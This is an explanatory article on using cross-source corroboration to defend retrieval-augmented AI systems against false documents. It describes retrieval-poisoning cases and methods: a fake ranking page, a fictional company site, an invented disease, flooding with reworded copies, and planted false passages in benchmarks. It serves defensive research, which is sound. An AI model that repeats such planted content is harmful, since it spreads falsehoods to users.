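# Corroboration across sources as a protection against false documents in retrieval

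## Why agreement between sources is evidence, and when it is not

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. A search program ranks web pages or stored files by how well they match the question, and the system copies the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k) into the model's input. The model sees nothing else from the collection. RAG gives a model facts that its training did not contain, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) lists it among the approaches to reducing hallucination, in which a model fluently states things that are false. But if a fetched document contains a falsehood, the model can repeat it in the answer.

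Corroboration is the obvious protection against false documents. A system that uses it asserts a claim (one checkable statement) only when a second source supports the claim and did not get it from the first. Otherwise, the system abstains or tells the user that the claim rests on one source. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether the second source got the claim from the first.

Ordinary web search now includes answers generated from retrieved pages. A team at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics between March 13 and April 21, 2026 (WashU, 2026). AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results, appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and nearly 65% of those phrased as questions, and cited about eight sources on average. The team checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the cited pages and found that about 11%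 were either unsupported or contradicted by those pages. This test only compares a summary with the pages it cites, so a summary that faithfully repeats a false page passes. The number of cited sources also doesn't measure how many separate origins (the reports, documents or people from which a claim first came) an answer had.

### One page, one answer

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He made up a contest in South Dakota, ranked himself first, and filled the other places with real colleagues, who had given permission, and some invented ones. Within 24 hours, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. He also published a page about traffic police who excel at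 hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview named his imaginary officers.

Almost nobody had ever searched for such a ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. A vote among passages would not have helped, because there were no opposing passages to count. Only requiring a second origin would have stopped the answer. Germain similarly expects AI answers to be good on Plato, where many sources agree, and poor on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news.

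Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from Germain by publishing her own page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named him as champion. Germain guesses this was because his BBC article had by then repeated the claim, though it said the claim was false, and a few blog posts had picked it up. If he is right, the chatbot treated an article debunking the claim as support for it.

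In the other case, a journalist came across a suspect website instead of creating one as a prank. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Justin Elliott (2026) describes investigating a Texas businessman for the newsroom ProPublica and finding the website of a company the man had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, it had more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage capacity at six hubs around the world. Elliott could find no trace of the executives he searched for. The Texas phone numbers were dead, and online they also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office. Someone had registered the domain that same year, through a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. The company does exist as a legal entity, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. Google's AI Overview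 still presented it as a going concern, and when Elliott searched for an award that the site claimed, the overview listed Brownsville among the "recent notable recipients". Techdirt (2026) reprinted the article under licence eight days after it first appeared.

Elliott did by hand what a corroboration step would automate. He looked for a second origin, found none, and began to doubt the first. He also ran into a problem that recurs in every automated version. The AI Overview looked like confirmation, but a reporter who counted it would have had two sources for the company that shared the same origin.

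### Two sources, two witnesses

Newsrooms have long had rules about finding a second source. PBS's current guidance, *Accuracy*, generally requires producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news or a controversial assertion. According to Checkology's *Watergate and “Woodstein”*, the Watergate reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein had an "unwritten rule" of finding at least two sources for any information about possible criminal wrongdoing. Older guidance for the BBC's news website, *Breaking News*, also aims for two independent sources but allows exceptions. The UK desk could sometimes run a story from the Press Association alone, though it was to treat details such as a death toll with caution until someone had confirmed them. Editors could also trust the BBC's own correspondents without a second source.

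These rules depend on the sources being independent. In Nieman Reports' *1981: Weighing Sources* (1981), Clark Mollenhoff, an investigative reporter turned journalism professor, criticized the Watergate reporters' practice on this point. By the accounts he had, Woodward's anonymous informant Deep Throat volunteered nothing new; Woodward told him what he already had, and Deep Throat indicated whether it was right or wrong. Mollenhoff did not consider this corroboration at all. He argued that the reporters could have produced a third and a fourth source the same way, by reciting the story to more people until some of them agreed that it was about right. Police, by contrast, rarely tell an informant what they know, and they press for physical details that other evidence can confirm. Mollenhoff added that one direct witness with a good record and no personal agenda is better than five people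 passing on hearsay, and that any two-source rule is "nonsense" without a standard for weighing the sources.

Some legal systems require corroboration. Prosecutors in Scotland need two sources of reliable and credible evidence that someone committed an offence, according to the *Statement on the Lord Advocate's reference to the Court of Appeal* from COPFS, the Scottish prosecution service. In 2023 seven appeal judges traced the history of this requirement and found that it originally meant two witnesses to prove a case, who did not have to be eyewitnesses (Judiciary of Scotland, *Judgment Summaries*, 2023). The treason clause of the US Constitution, reproduced in Justia's *Treason*, is stricter about what the witnesses must agree on. It allows a conviction only on a confession in open court or on the testimony of two witnesses "to the same overt Act", so two people who each saw a different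 suspicious act do not satisfy it. A retrieval system must likewise decide whether two passages on the same topic support the same claim.

Corroboration in law does not always require accounts with independent origins, which a retrieval system needs. Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences* reports a ruling by a full bench of the Scottish appeal court that a complainer's disclosure to a third party soon after a sexual offence is corroborative even if the complainer showed no distress. One judge warned that this effectively removes corroboration where the identity of the perpetrator is at issue. A prompt disclosure can be evidence, since someone who invented the charge months later would not have made it. But the third party's knowledge of the offence comes from the complainer, so the two accounts have the same origin.

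Xie and Ni want to bring the journalists' habit into AI systems. They object that many systems for checking AI output use a single retrieval channel, and their own system checks claims against the original document, Wikipedia and the open web. This helps protect against the gaps and biases of one search engine, but the sources may still not be independent, because an encyclopedia entry and a news page can both be based on the same press release.

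### What agreement is worth

Take a yes-or-no question with no reason beforehand to favour either answer, so that the odds of yes are 1 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, reports yes. Such a report has probability 0.8 if the true answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two numbers, the likelihood ratio:

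posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | yes) / P(report | no) = 1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

One report gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 80%. If a second source gathered its information separately, its chance of error does not depend on whether the first source erred, so a matching report multiplies the odds by 4 again. Two such reports give odds of 16 to 1 (94.1%), and three give 64 to 1 (98.5%).

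Now suppose that the second and third reports are reprints of the first. Once the first report is a yes, the reprints will be a yes too, whatever the truth is. Each has probability 1 in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and three copies leave the odds at 4 to 1. The probability stays at 80%. (Reports that share only some of their information fall in between.)

The starting odds matter as much as the number of reports. Even odds are too high for a claim such as the existence of a global oil-storage firm that no one in the trade has mentioned. If the claim starts at odds of 1 to 99, the same three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%.

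Agreement counts for more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. It then gives any particular wrong answer 2% of the time, so the likelihood ratio between the answer it reports and any single rival is 0.8 to 0.02, or 40. Two separate sources making honest mistakes will seldom give the same wrong date or name. An attacker, however, can put the same falsehood in every document. Those documents appear whether or not the claim is true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 however many there are.

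Models do not reliably make this discount on their own. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four language models to judge whether 80 false claims about invented people were true or false. When three identical reprints under different outlets' names replaced a single report, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. By the arithmetic above, the reprints should have changed nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted 93% on a single report.

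Sources also disagree, and then the simplest policy is to follow the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for it in 1785, in what is now the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number of voters face a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that they err independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. For three voters the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

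p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896 for p = 0.8

A majority of three such sources is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five 94.2%. The 89.6% is lower than the 98.5% above because it includes split votes. All three sources agree 52% of the time, and their shared answer is then right in 98.5% of cases. The other 48% of the time they split two to one. One yes and one no cancel out, leaving the evidence of a single source, so the majority is right in only 80% of those cases. A system that asserts only unanimous answers is therefore much more reliable when it answers than one that accepts any majority, but it gives no answer almost half the time.

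Condorcet's conditions, that voters are independent and that each does better than chance, can both fail in retrieval. If two of three passages are copies of one report, they always vote together and the third can never outvote them, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single page. With p at 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and more voters make it worse. This could happen in the top-k even though most web pages are presumably honest about most things, because the top-k is not a random sample of them. The search step selects passages for their match to the question, so someone who writes a page for that very question has a good chance of a place among them. On a subject with little written about it, such as competitive hot dog eating among journalists, every retrieved page could be wrong.

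### Four situations

A false claim can reach the model in four ways, which call for different defences.

- One false document is among the passages, and no other passage bears on the claim. Germain's page was in this position on its first day, and so was the Brownsville website.
- Several passages are copies of one document. Nobody need intend any harm: newspapers reprint agency stories, the titles of one owner share articles, and Techdirt's licensed reprint puts Elliott's work on a second website. If the original contains an error, so do the copies.
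- One party places many documents with the same falsehood where a search will find them. This is flooding. The wording may differ from page to page, and the pages may sit on many sites, as in the pro-Russian Pravda network.
- Distinct sources agree to state the same falsehood without copying each other's text. This is collusion.

An experiment by the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team resembles flooding on a very small scale. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how they invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. By April of that year, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all treating the condition as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints in good faith, which added more documents that traced back to the same team. The case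 is weaker evidence about retrieval than Germain's, because the chatbots may have learned of the condition in training rather than from a search.

A two-source rule protects against a single false document, provided the system abstains when it finds only one source. The rule protects against copies only if the system detects that they are copies, which it can sometimes do from the text. If an attacker floods the system with freshly worded pages, the text no longer shows that they are related, although common ownership or timing may still reveal a single author. Colluding sources may leave no such trace, and Metales and colleagues call them an open problem.

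Requiring two independent sources also withholds true claims along with false ones, because many true claims have only one independent source, at least at first. But a single article can rest on several origins. For ProPublica's investigation of the Texas businessman, reporters pulled old lawsuits, property records and corporate filings. The four documents about bixonimania, on the other hand, all rest on one origin. A program that counts web pages undercounts the origins in the first case and overcounts them in the second.

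A full corroboration procedure has six steps. The system compares passages to find which of them make the same claim, and takes a vote among the answers they support. It gives more weight to sources with a good record. It looks for copied text and groups the copies, then estimates how many separate origins the groups have. Finally, it asserts a claim only if the claim's independent support meets a threshold.

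## What a model does when it weighs the passages itself

The usual RAG design carries out none of these steps. A program puts all the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt (the text a model receives as input) and asks the model for an answer. If two passages disagree, or if four repeat the same press release, the model has to deal with that while writing its answer.

The design needs only one call to the model, and it works well when the passages are true. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered about 90% of a set of trivia questions correctly from unaltered passages.

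### One false passage against what the model knows

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a passage is false. For each of 15 systems, they picked the questions it had answered correctly without documents. They then edited one assertion in a supporting passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider". In a strict version of the prompt, they told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even where they looked mistaken, while in a soft version they let it override the documents from its own knowledge.

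With the strict prompt, GPT-5.6 replaced its correct answer with the planted one about 20% of the time, and with the soft prompt 8 or 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 13 to 19% of the time with the strict prompt and 3 to 8% with the soft one, depending on where the false assertion appeared in the text. Four small open models averaged 34 to 43% with the strict prompt. Four agents trained to use search engines had the highest rates, at 44 to 52% with the strict prompt and 36 to 40% with the soft one. An operator who writes a strict prompt to stop a model from inventing facts therefore also makes it more likely to repeat the claims in a false document.

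Asking the model to check the passages may not help either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models problems along with a proposed answer, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). They measured whether a model could tell that the proposal was wrong and whether it used the proposal in its answer. On logic problems, models that had rejected a wrong proposal when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. So if a system has a checking step, a program should probably enforce the result, since the model may not act on its own verdict.

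Kawada and Kellis also compared the models with Bayes' rule. In the rule, the prior odds enter at full strength. Their formula for a model's final odds between a proposed answer v and a rival y raises the initial odds to a power w:

final odds = (initial odds)^w × effect of the evidence

A Bayesian reasoner has w = 1, which means it counts its initial odds in full. On arithmetic problems, the models' values ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. At w = 0.5, initial odds of 100 to 1 against a wrong answer count as only 10 to 1, so a false passage can persuade the model much more easily than it should. The models also more readily accepted the kinds of wrong answer they already tended to give. The same evidence could help a weak model but harm a strong one, because the strong model had more correct answers to lose.

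### What makes one passage beat another

Often the model has no information about the subject beyond the passages. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) did an early study of what determines the model's answer in such cases, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*. They collected real web paragraphs on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed a model one paragraph for each side. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

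They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line at the top identifying the question the text was about raised it substantially. A page like Germain's, written for one exact query, therefore has an advantage both in getting into the top-k and in the model's answer.

Wan and colleagues tested models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4, and showed them only two paragraphs at once. They also left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models had little information about who wrote each paragraph.

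Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, supplied the names. They tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on invented people, buildings and companies, about which no model could have prior knowledge. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that differed in a single value, such as a date of birth. The score for a pair of sources was the change in the probability of answer A when the tables got source labels:

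source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

The experiment presented every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour either the first table or the second. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any named source to one marked as having none, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference.

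This sensible-looking ranking depends entirely on the label. None of the agencies existed, but a name like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" was enough to sway the models. The models also did not often decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right answer for two unlabelled tables that contradict each other, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%. The highest average was 59%, from Qwen2.5 32B.

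### Repetition counts as support

Schuster and colleagues next let several weak sources contradict a strong one. A government agency stood behind one value and social media users behind the other, in three layouts:

- Two users each had their own table, and the tables were identical.
- The same two users appeared together in the heading of a single table.
- One user's table appeared twice.

The models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources stood behind it. With two separate tables, all 13 models switched to the social media value, and the average preference moved by 34 percentage points. Repeating one user's table moved it by 30 points, although the repetition added no evidence. Attributing a single table to both users moved it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's value. If the models were weighing corroboration, the second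 user should have had more effect than the repeated table, because only the user could be an independent source.

An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen original and tuned a second version on pairs of prompts, where U has no repetition and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimized

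0.2 × KL(original on U ‖ tuned on U) + 0.8 × KL(original on U ‖ tuned on R)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps the tuned model close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second trains it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original would have answered the same prompt without the repetition.

This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when the model weighed a government source against an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and private persons as sources, but the improvement carried over to source types it had not included. However, the model learns to disregard repeated tables, which is different from learning to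 recognize independent ones. The repeated tables were exact duplicates, which a program could delete, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method works on ordinary web text.

Real retrieved passages are seldom identical, so models also need to be tested on reworded copies. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built a dataset called GroupQA from 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue one side or the other. He first recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. Depending on the condition, these were either distinct documents or GPT-4o paraphrases of a single document.

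The paraphrases changed more answers than the distinct documents did. Llama 3.1 70B changed 69.8% of its answers with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct documents, and the three other models also changed more with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points. Distinct documents changed more answers when the prompt held only one or two, but the paraphrases overtook them as more were added. When distinct documents did change an answer, it took fewer of them (an average of 1.27 for Llama, against 1.67 for paraphrases).

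Each of these rates comes from 200 questions, so a gap of six or seven points in one model could be chance, but a gap in all four models is harder to dismiss. The sets may also have differed in quality. Naphade rated most of the web documents as weak evidence but did not use the ratings in the experiment, so a distinct set could contain several poor arguments while a paraphrase set repeated one good argument in GPT-4o's tidy prose. Even if this difference in quality explains the whole gap, an attacker can also use a model to paraphrase one good argument.

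Including opposing documents in the prompt helped somewhat. When Naphade started the models with one document on each side, they needed more evidence to change their answers, and repetition had less effect. In this setup, distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but smaller models did not consistently show this. Naphade suggests that systems should retrieve dissenting documents. That would not help with a made-up hot dog contest, because there are no dissenting documents about it to retrieve.

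The order of the documents also mattered. With one document for and one against, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the supporting document came first. This effect is small compared with that of repetition, and a system can average it out by shuffling the passages. *RAG-Stress* varied the position of a false assertion inside a text and found that it was most effective at the end, on average, so no single position is safe.

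A user cannot reliably find out which passage decided the answer by asking the model. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed the documents one at a time to check. Llama named the right one for 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for a random guess among about nine documents.

### Copies with a note attached

The system could also tell the model which passages are copies. Metales and colleagues tested this in the judge experiment that produced the reprint figures above. The four judges included Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and phi4, with 14 billion. The prompt told the judge that it was a careful fact-checker and listed the news reports before the claim. Each report was a single sentence that gave the name of an invented outlet and a detail, for example that someone named Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima.

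The 80 claims were lies only because they contradicted values that the experimenters had assigned, which no judge could know. The judges therefore accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies in almost every condition. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the lies, so the acceptances in the table below come from the reports. The table shows the share of the 80 lies that each judge accepted.

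| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies, different outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
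| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of their sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets. Three copies from one outlet were no more effective than a single report, so the rise in acceptance came entirely from the three different outlet names. Both repetition and the variety of outlets affected phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording. It accepted every lie that came in three different wordings, and significantly fewer that came in three identical copies. Giving less weight to identical text is a better rule than counting outlets, because identical text suggests copying, but rewording the copies defeats it.

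Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt does not explain phi4's drop, because phi4 accepted 93% of the lies when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop comes from answers that ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, which counted as rejections. Without those answers, phi4 accepted 61% of the lies with ten copies. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted lies less often when three identical copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News than when they carried invented names.

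A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. A table that listed each report's outlet and original source, without any instruction, worked better than the note on Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table did not affect phi4 either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of lies when it saw one report. Had it counted sources correctly, it would have accepted about as many when a note said the copies were not independent. Instead it accepted none, and it accepted none of the true claims about invented people either, because it took the note as a warning about the claim. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any judge. This asymmetry helps keep out lies, but a system would also keep out a true agency story if it correctly labeled it as one.

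Part of the severity comes from forcing the judges to choose between true and false. When they could also answer "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 89% of the lies on one report and for all of them with the note, which is close to what correct counting would give. Unlabelled copies remained a problem even with this option. Three copies raised the share of lies judged "True" from 11% to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33% to 96% for phi4. A system that relies on the model to abstain will therefore abstain less as copies accumulate.

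Prior knowledge gave some protection. For lies that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. But the judges accepted true updates to known facts about as rarely, with phi4's rate rising from 5% to 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 11%.

All four judges are older than the newest models, and two are small enough to run on a personal computer, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how a current flagship would perform. The models tested by Schuster and colleagues and by Naphade are no newer. Newer models may have fewer of these problems, but *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, found that an instruction to count each source once helped some recent models and harmed others. An operator who wants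 to rely on such an instruction has to test it on the particular model, and again after each upgrade. Removing copies before they reach the model avoids depending on how it responds to an instruction, and in the later experiments of Metales and colleagues, all four judges accepted fewer copied lies when copies were removed.

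## Deciding whether two passages make the same claim

Before a program can count support for a claim, it must identify which passages are about the same thing. It splits the passages into claims, puts names, dates and units into a common form, and labels each pair of claims as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated. Every later step relies on these labels, so a wrong label can add support that does not exist or make two true passages appear to contradict each other.

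### From passages to claims

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "atomic fact" for a short, self-contained statement of a single piece of information. Atomic facts are easier to compare than whole documents. In tests for *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged whether a document contradicted itself only about three times out of four.

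The method that needs the least computation treats each sentence as a claim. But a program can't compare a sentence like "It opened two years later" with other passages, because its meaning depends on the sentence before it. A language model can write the claims instead. Xie and Ni ask one for up to ten claims per news summary, with attention to names, dates and numbers. They have no separate step that replaces pronouns with names, so some of their claims still depend on context.

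A claim can also be written as a triple of subject, relation and object. In an example from *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes (Coltsfoot, supports, sleep). This removes the persuasive opening, but it can just as easily remove a qualifier the claim needs, such as "may" or "in mice".

The program then has to recognize that "CDC" and "Centers for Disease Control" name the same body, and that 90 minutes is the same as 1.5 hours. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks technical claims, converts performance figures to standard units and records how each source measured them.

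### What an entailment label means

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Marta Lind founded the company in Leeds in 2009" entails "Marta Lind founded the company in 2009". The second does not entail the first, because it omits the place. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *LegalWiz* (2025), a paper on contradictions in legal documents, defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true "under the same interpretation".

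Developers train an NLI model on a large set of sentence pairs that people have labelled. Given a new pair, the model outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The label describes only how the two texts relate, so "Paris is in Italy" entails "Paris is in Europe" even though the first sentence is false.

Comparing every pair of passages takes 10 comparisons for five passages and 190 for twenty, and more if the passages are split into sentences. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and cost of three ways to detect conflicts, using 5,000 pairs of documents. A language model that judged every pair was right 95.1% of the time and cost $34. A small classifier was right 89.2% of the time with no model fees. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to the language model gave 90.8% accuracy for $12.80. This combined method still missed about one conflict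 in seven, even though GPT-4o had planted the conflicts for the test. It did somewhat worse on a set of ambiguous questions where the differences between documents arose naturally.

### MIRAGE's graph of claims

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, use entailment labels to filter passages before a model writes a long answer. Their system builds a graph in which the claims are points and the labels are links between them. It retrieves 20 passages and then works as follows:

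1. It treats each sentence as a claim and records which passage and web domain the sentence came from.
2. It pairs claims from different passages if they have enough words in common. The number of shared words, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter claim, must be at least 0.62.
3. An NLI model labels up to 400 of these pairs as supporting or contradicting, and the system ignores neutral ones.
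4. For up to eight claims, the system searches for counter-evidence by adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "retraction" to the claim.
5. It scores each claim, then removes claims one at a time as long as a removal leaves a better-supported and more consistent set.
6. A gate checks the remaining set. If more than 98% of its links are contradictions, or its claims come from fewer than two web domains, the system discards the passages and the model answers from memory. Otherwise the model sees only the claims that survived.

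The labelling in step 3 uses two weights:

support = max(0, 2 × P(entailment) − 1)

contradiction = P(contradiction)

The larger weight determines the label. Suppose the NLI model gives a pair a 60% probability of entailment and a 30% probability of contradiction. The weights are then 0.2 for entailment and 0.3 for contradiction, so the system records a contradiction even though entailment was twice as likely.

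The score in step 5 is

log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × domain trust + 0.3 × search score

Eletter and colleagues give an example with invented passages about Alan Turing. Wikipedia's dates for his birth and death are supported by one other passage, from Britannica, and score 0.69 + 0.45 + 0.26 = 1.40. A true claim from the Stanford philosophy encyclopedia, that he introduced the Turing machine in 1936, has no supporting passage and scores 0.64. A false claim that he led the Manhattan Project is also unsupported and scores 0.34. These last two claims have almost the same search score, so nearly all of the difference comes from the rating of the web domain.

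To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite true passages so that each contained at least one factual error. They then scored the answers for factual accuracy by checking each claim against a web search. The table gives the average scores out of 100 when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 without any passages.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
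|---|---|---|
| All true | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The middle row is the best evidence for the graph, because there the system often had true claims to keep. In the bottom row the gate discarded the passages for every question, so 78.0 is roughly the model's score from memory alone. Memory would not help with a subject the model knows nothing about, such as Germain's hot dog contest. Even when all the passages were true, the gate discarded them for about 13% of questions.

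It isn't clear how much of the protection comes from detecting contradictions. When all passages were false, removing the limit on contradictions lowered the score only from 78.0 to 74.2, while removing the requirement for two web domains lowered it to 57.3. One possible reason is that the instructions for writing the false passages forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a single "unknown" domain. If the false passages lost their addresses in the rewriting, the gate could have blocked them for that reason alone. Two passages with the same origin can also meet the requirement, as Elliott's article and Techdirt's reprint of it would have.

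### Cordon-MAS's agreement test

Yu and colleagues doubt that finding contradictions is enough if the model is left to act on them. They told the model DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions among the passages, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know". On two sets of questions, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer) fell only from 34% to 24%. The measurement is slightly unclear, since they also count "I don't know" in 82% of cases, which brings the total to more than 100%. They report that in the attacks that still succeeded, the model identified contradictions in its written reasoning but endorsed the false claim anyway. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking and answering on logic problems.

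Their system therefore never shows the passages to the model call that writes the answer. One call turns the passages into triples, a second checks the triples against each other, and a third judges whether the approved triples are enough to answer the question. A fourth writes the answer from the approved triples alone.

Two triples agree if they come from different documents and meet three conditions:

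- Their subjects match once the program has ignored capital letters and expanded abbreviations.
- Their relations are the same or belong to one group of synonyms, such as "causes", "induces" and "triggers".
- Their objects share more than half of their words, counting each distinct word once.

The support S for a claim is the fraction of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. Its influence I measures how much the answer changes when the claim is left out. The two combine into a risk score:

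R = I × (1 − S)

The system rejects a claim if its risk, R, is above 0.65 and approves it if R is 0.45 or less. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support has a risk of 0.9, so the system rejects it. If half of the other claims agree with it, its risk falls to 0.45 and the system approves it. The formula targets a lone document that would decide the answer by itself.

The attack success rate fell from 27.5% for ordinary RAG to 2.1% over five sets of about 50 questions each. In a separate test of the components, removing the agreement check raised the rate from 6% to 41%.

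A larger sample did not reproduce the 92.4% figure. When Yu and colleagues drew 100 new questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the attack succeeded against the same check 46.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% on the original 50. They attribute the difference mainly to the new sample, which had more false documents that agreed with each other. Asking the model whether each claim was plausible given its own knowledge lowered the rate to 26.5%, compared with 65.3% with no defence. They consider the larger sample more reliable for SciFact.

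The system also answered only 60% of questions when nobody had planted false documents. Its answers were right more often than those of ordinary RAG, but because it declined so many questions, it correctly answered about 49% of all questions, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG.

### When true passages seem to contradict each other

Suppose a search for the founding date of Calder Optical Instruments, an invented company, returns three passages:

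- A newspaper profile: "Marta Lind founded Calder Optical Instruments in 2009."
- A company register: "Calder Optical Instruments incorporated in 2011."
- A business directory: "Calder Optical Instruments, established in 2011."

Lind started the business in 2009 and registered it as a company two years later, so the newspaper and the register are both right. Their sentences share four of the six words in the shorter one, an overlap of 0.67, which is enough for MIRAGE to compare them. An NLI model that treats founding and incorporation as the same event will label the two sentences a contradiction. It will probably also label the register and the directory as agreeing. The answer "2011" then has two supporters and "2009" has none, although 2009 is the right answer to the question.

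Triples can avoid this error if the program keeps "founded" and "incorporated" apart. Cordon-MAS's written rule would do so, because none of its five synonym groups contains either verb. But the rule would also fail to match "founded in 2009" with "established in 2009", so a true claim would lose a supporting source. A longer list of synonyms would restore that source but might merge founding with incorporation again. The directory's "established" could mean either, and a synonym list cannot determine which its editors meant.

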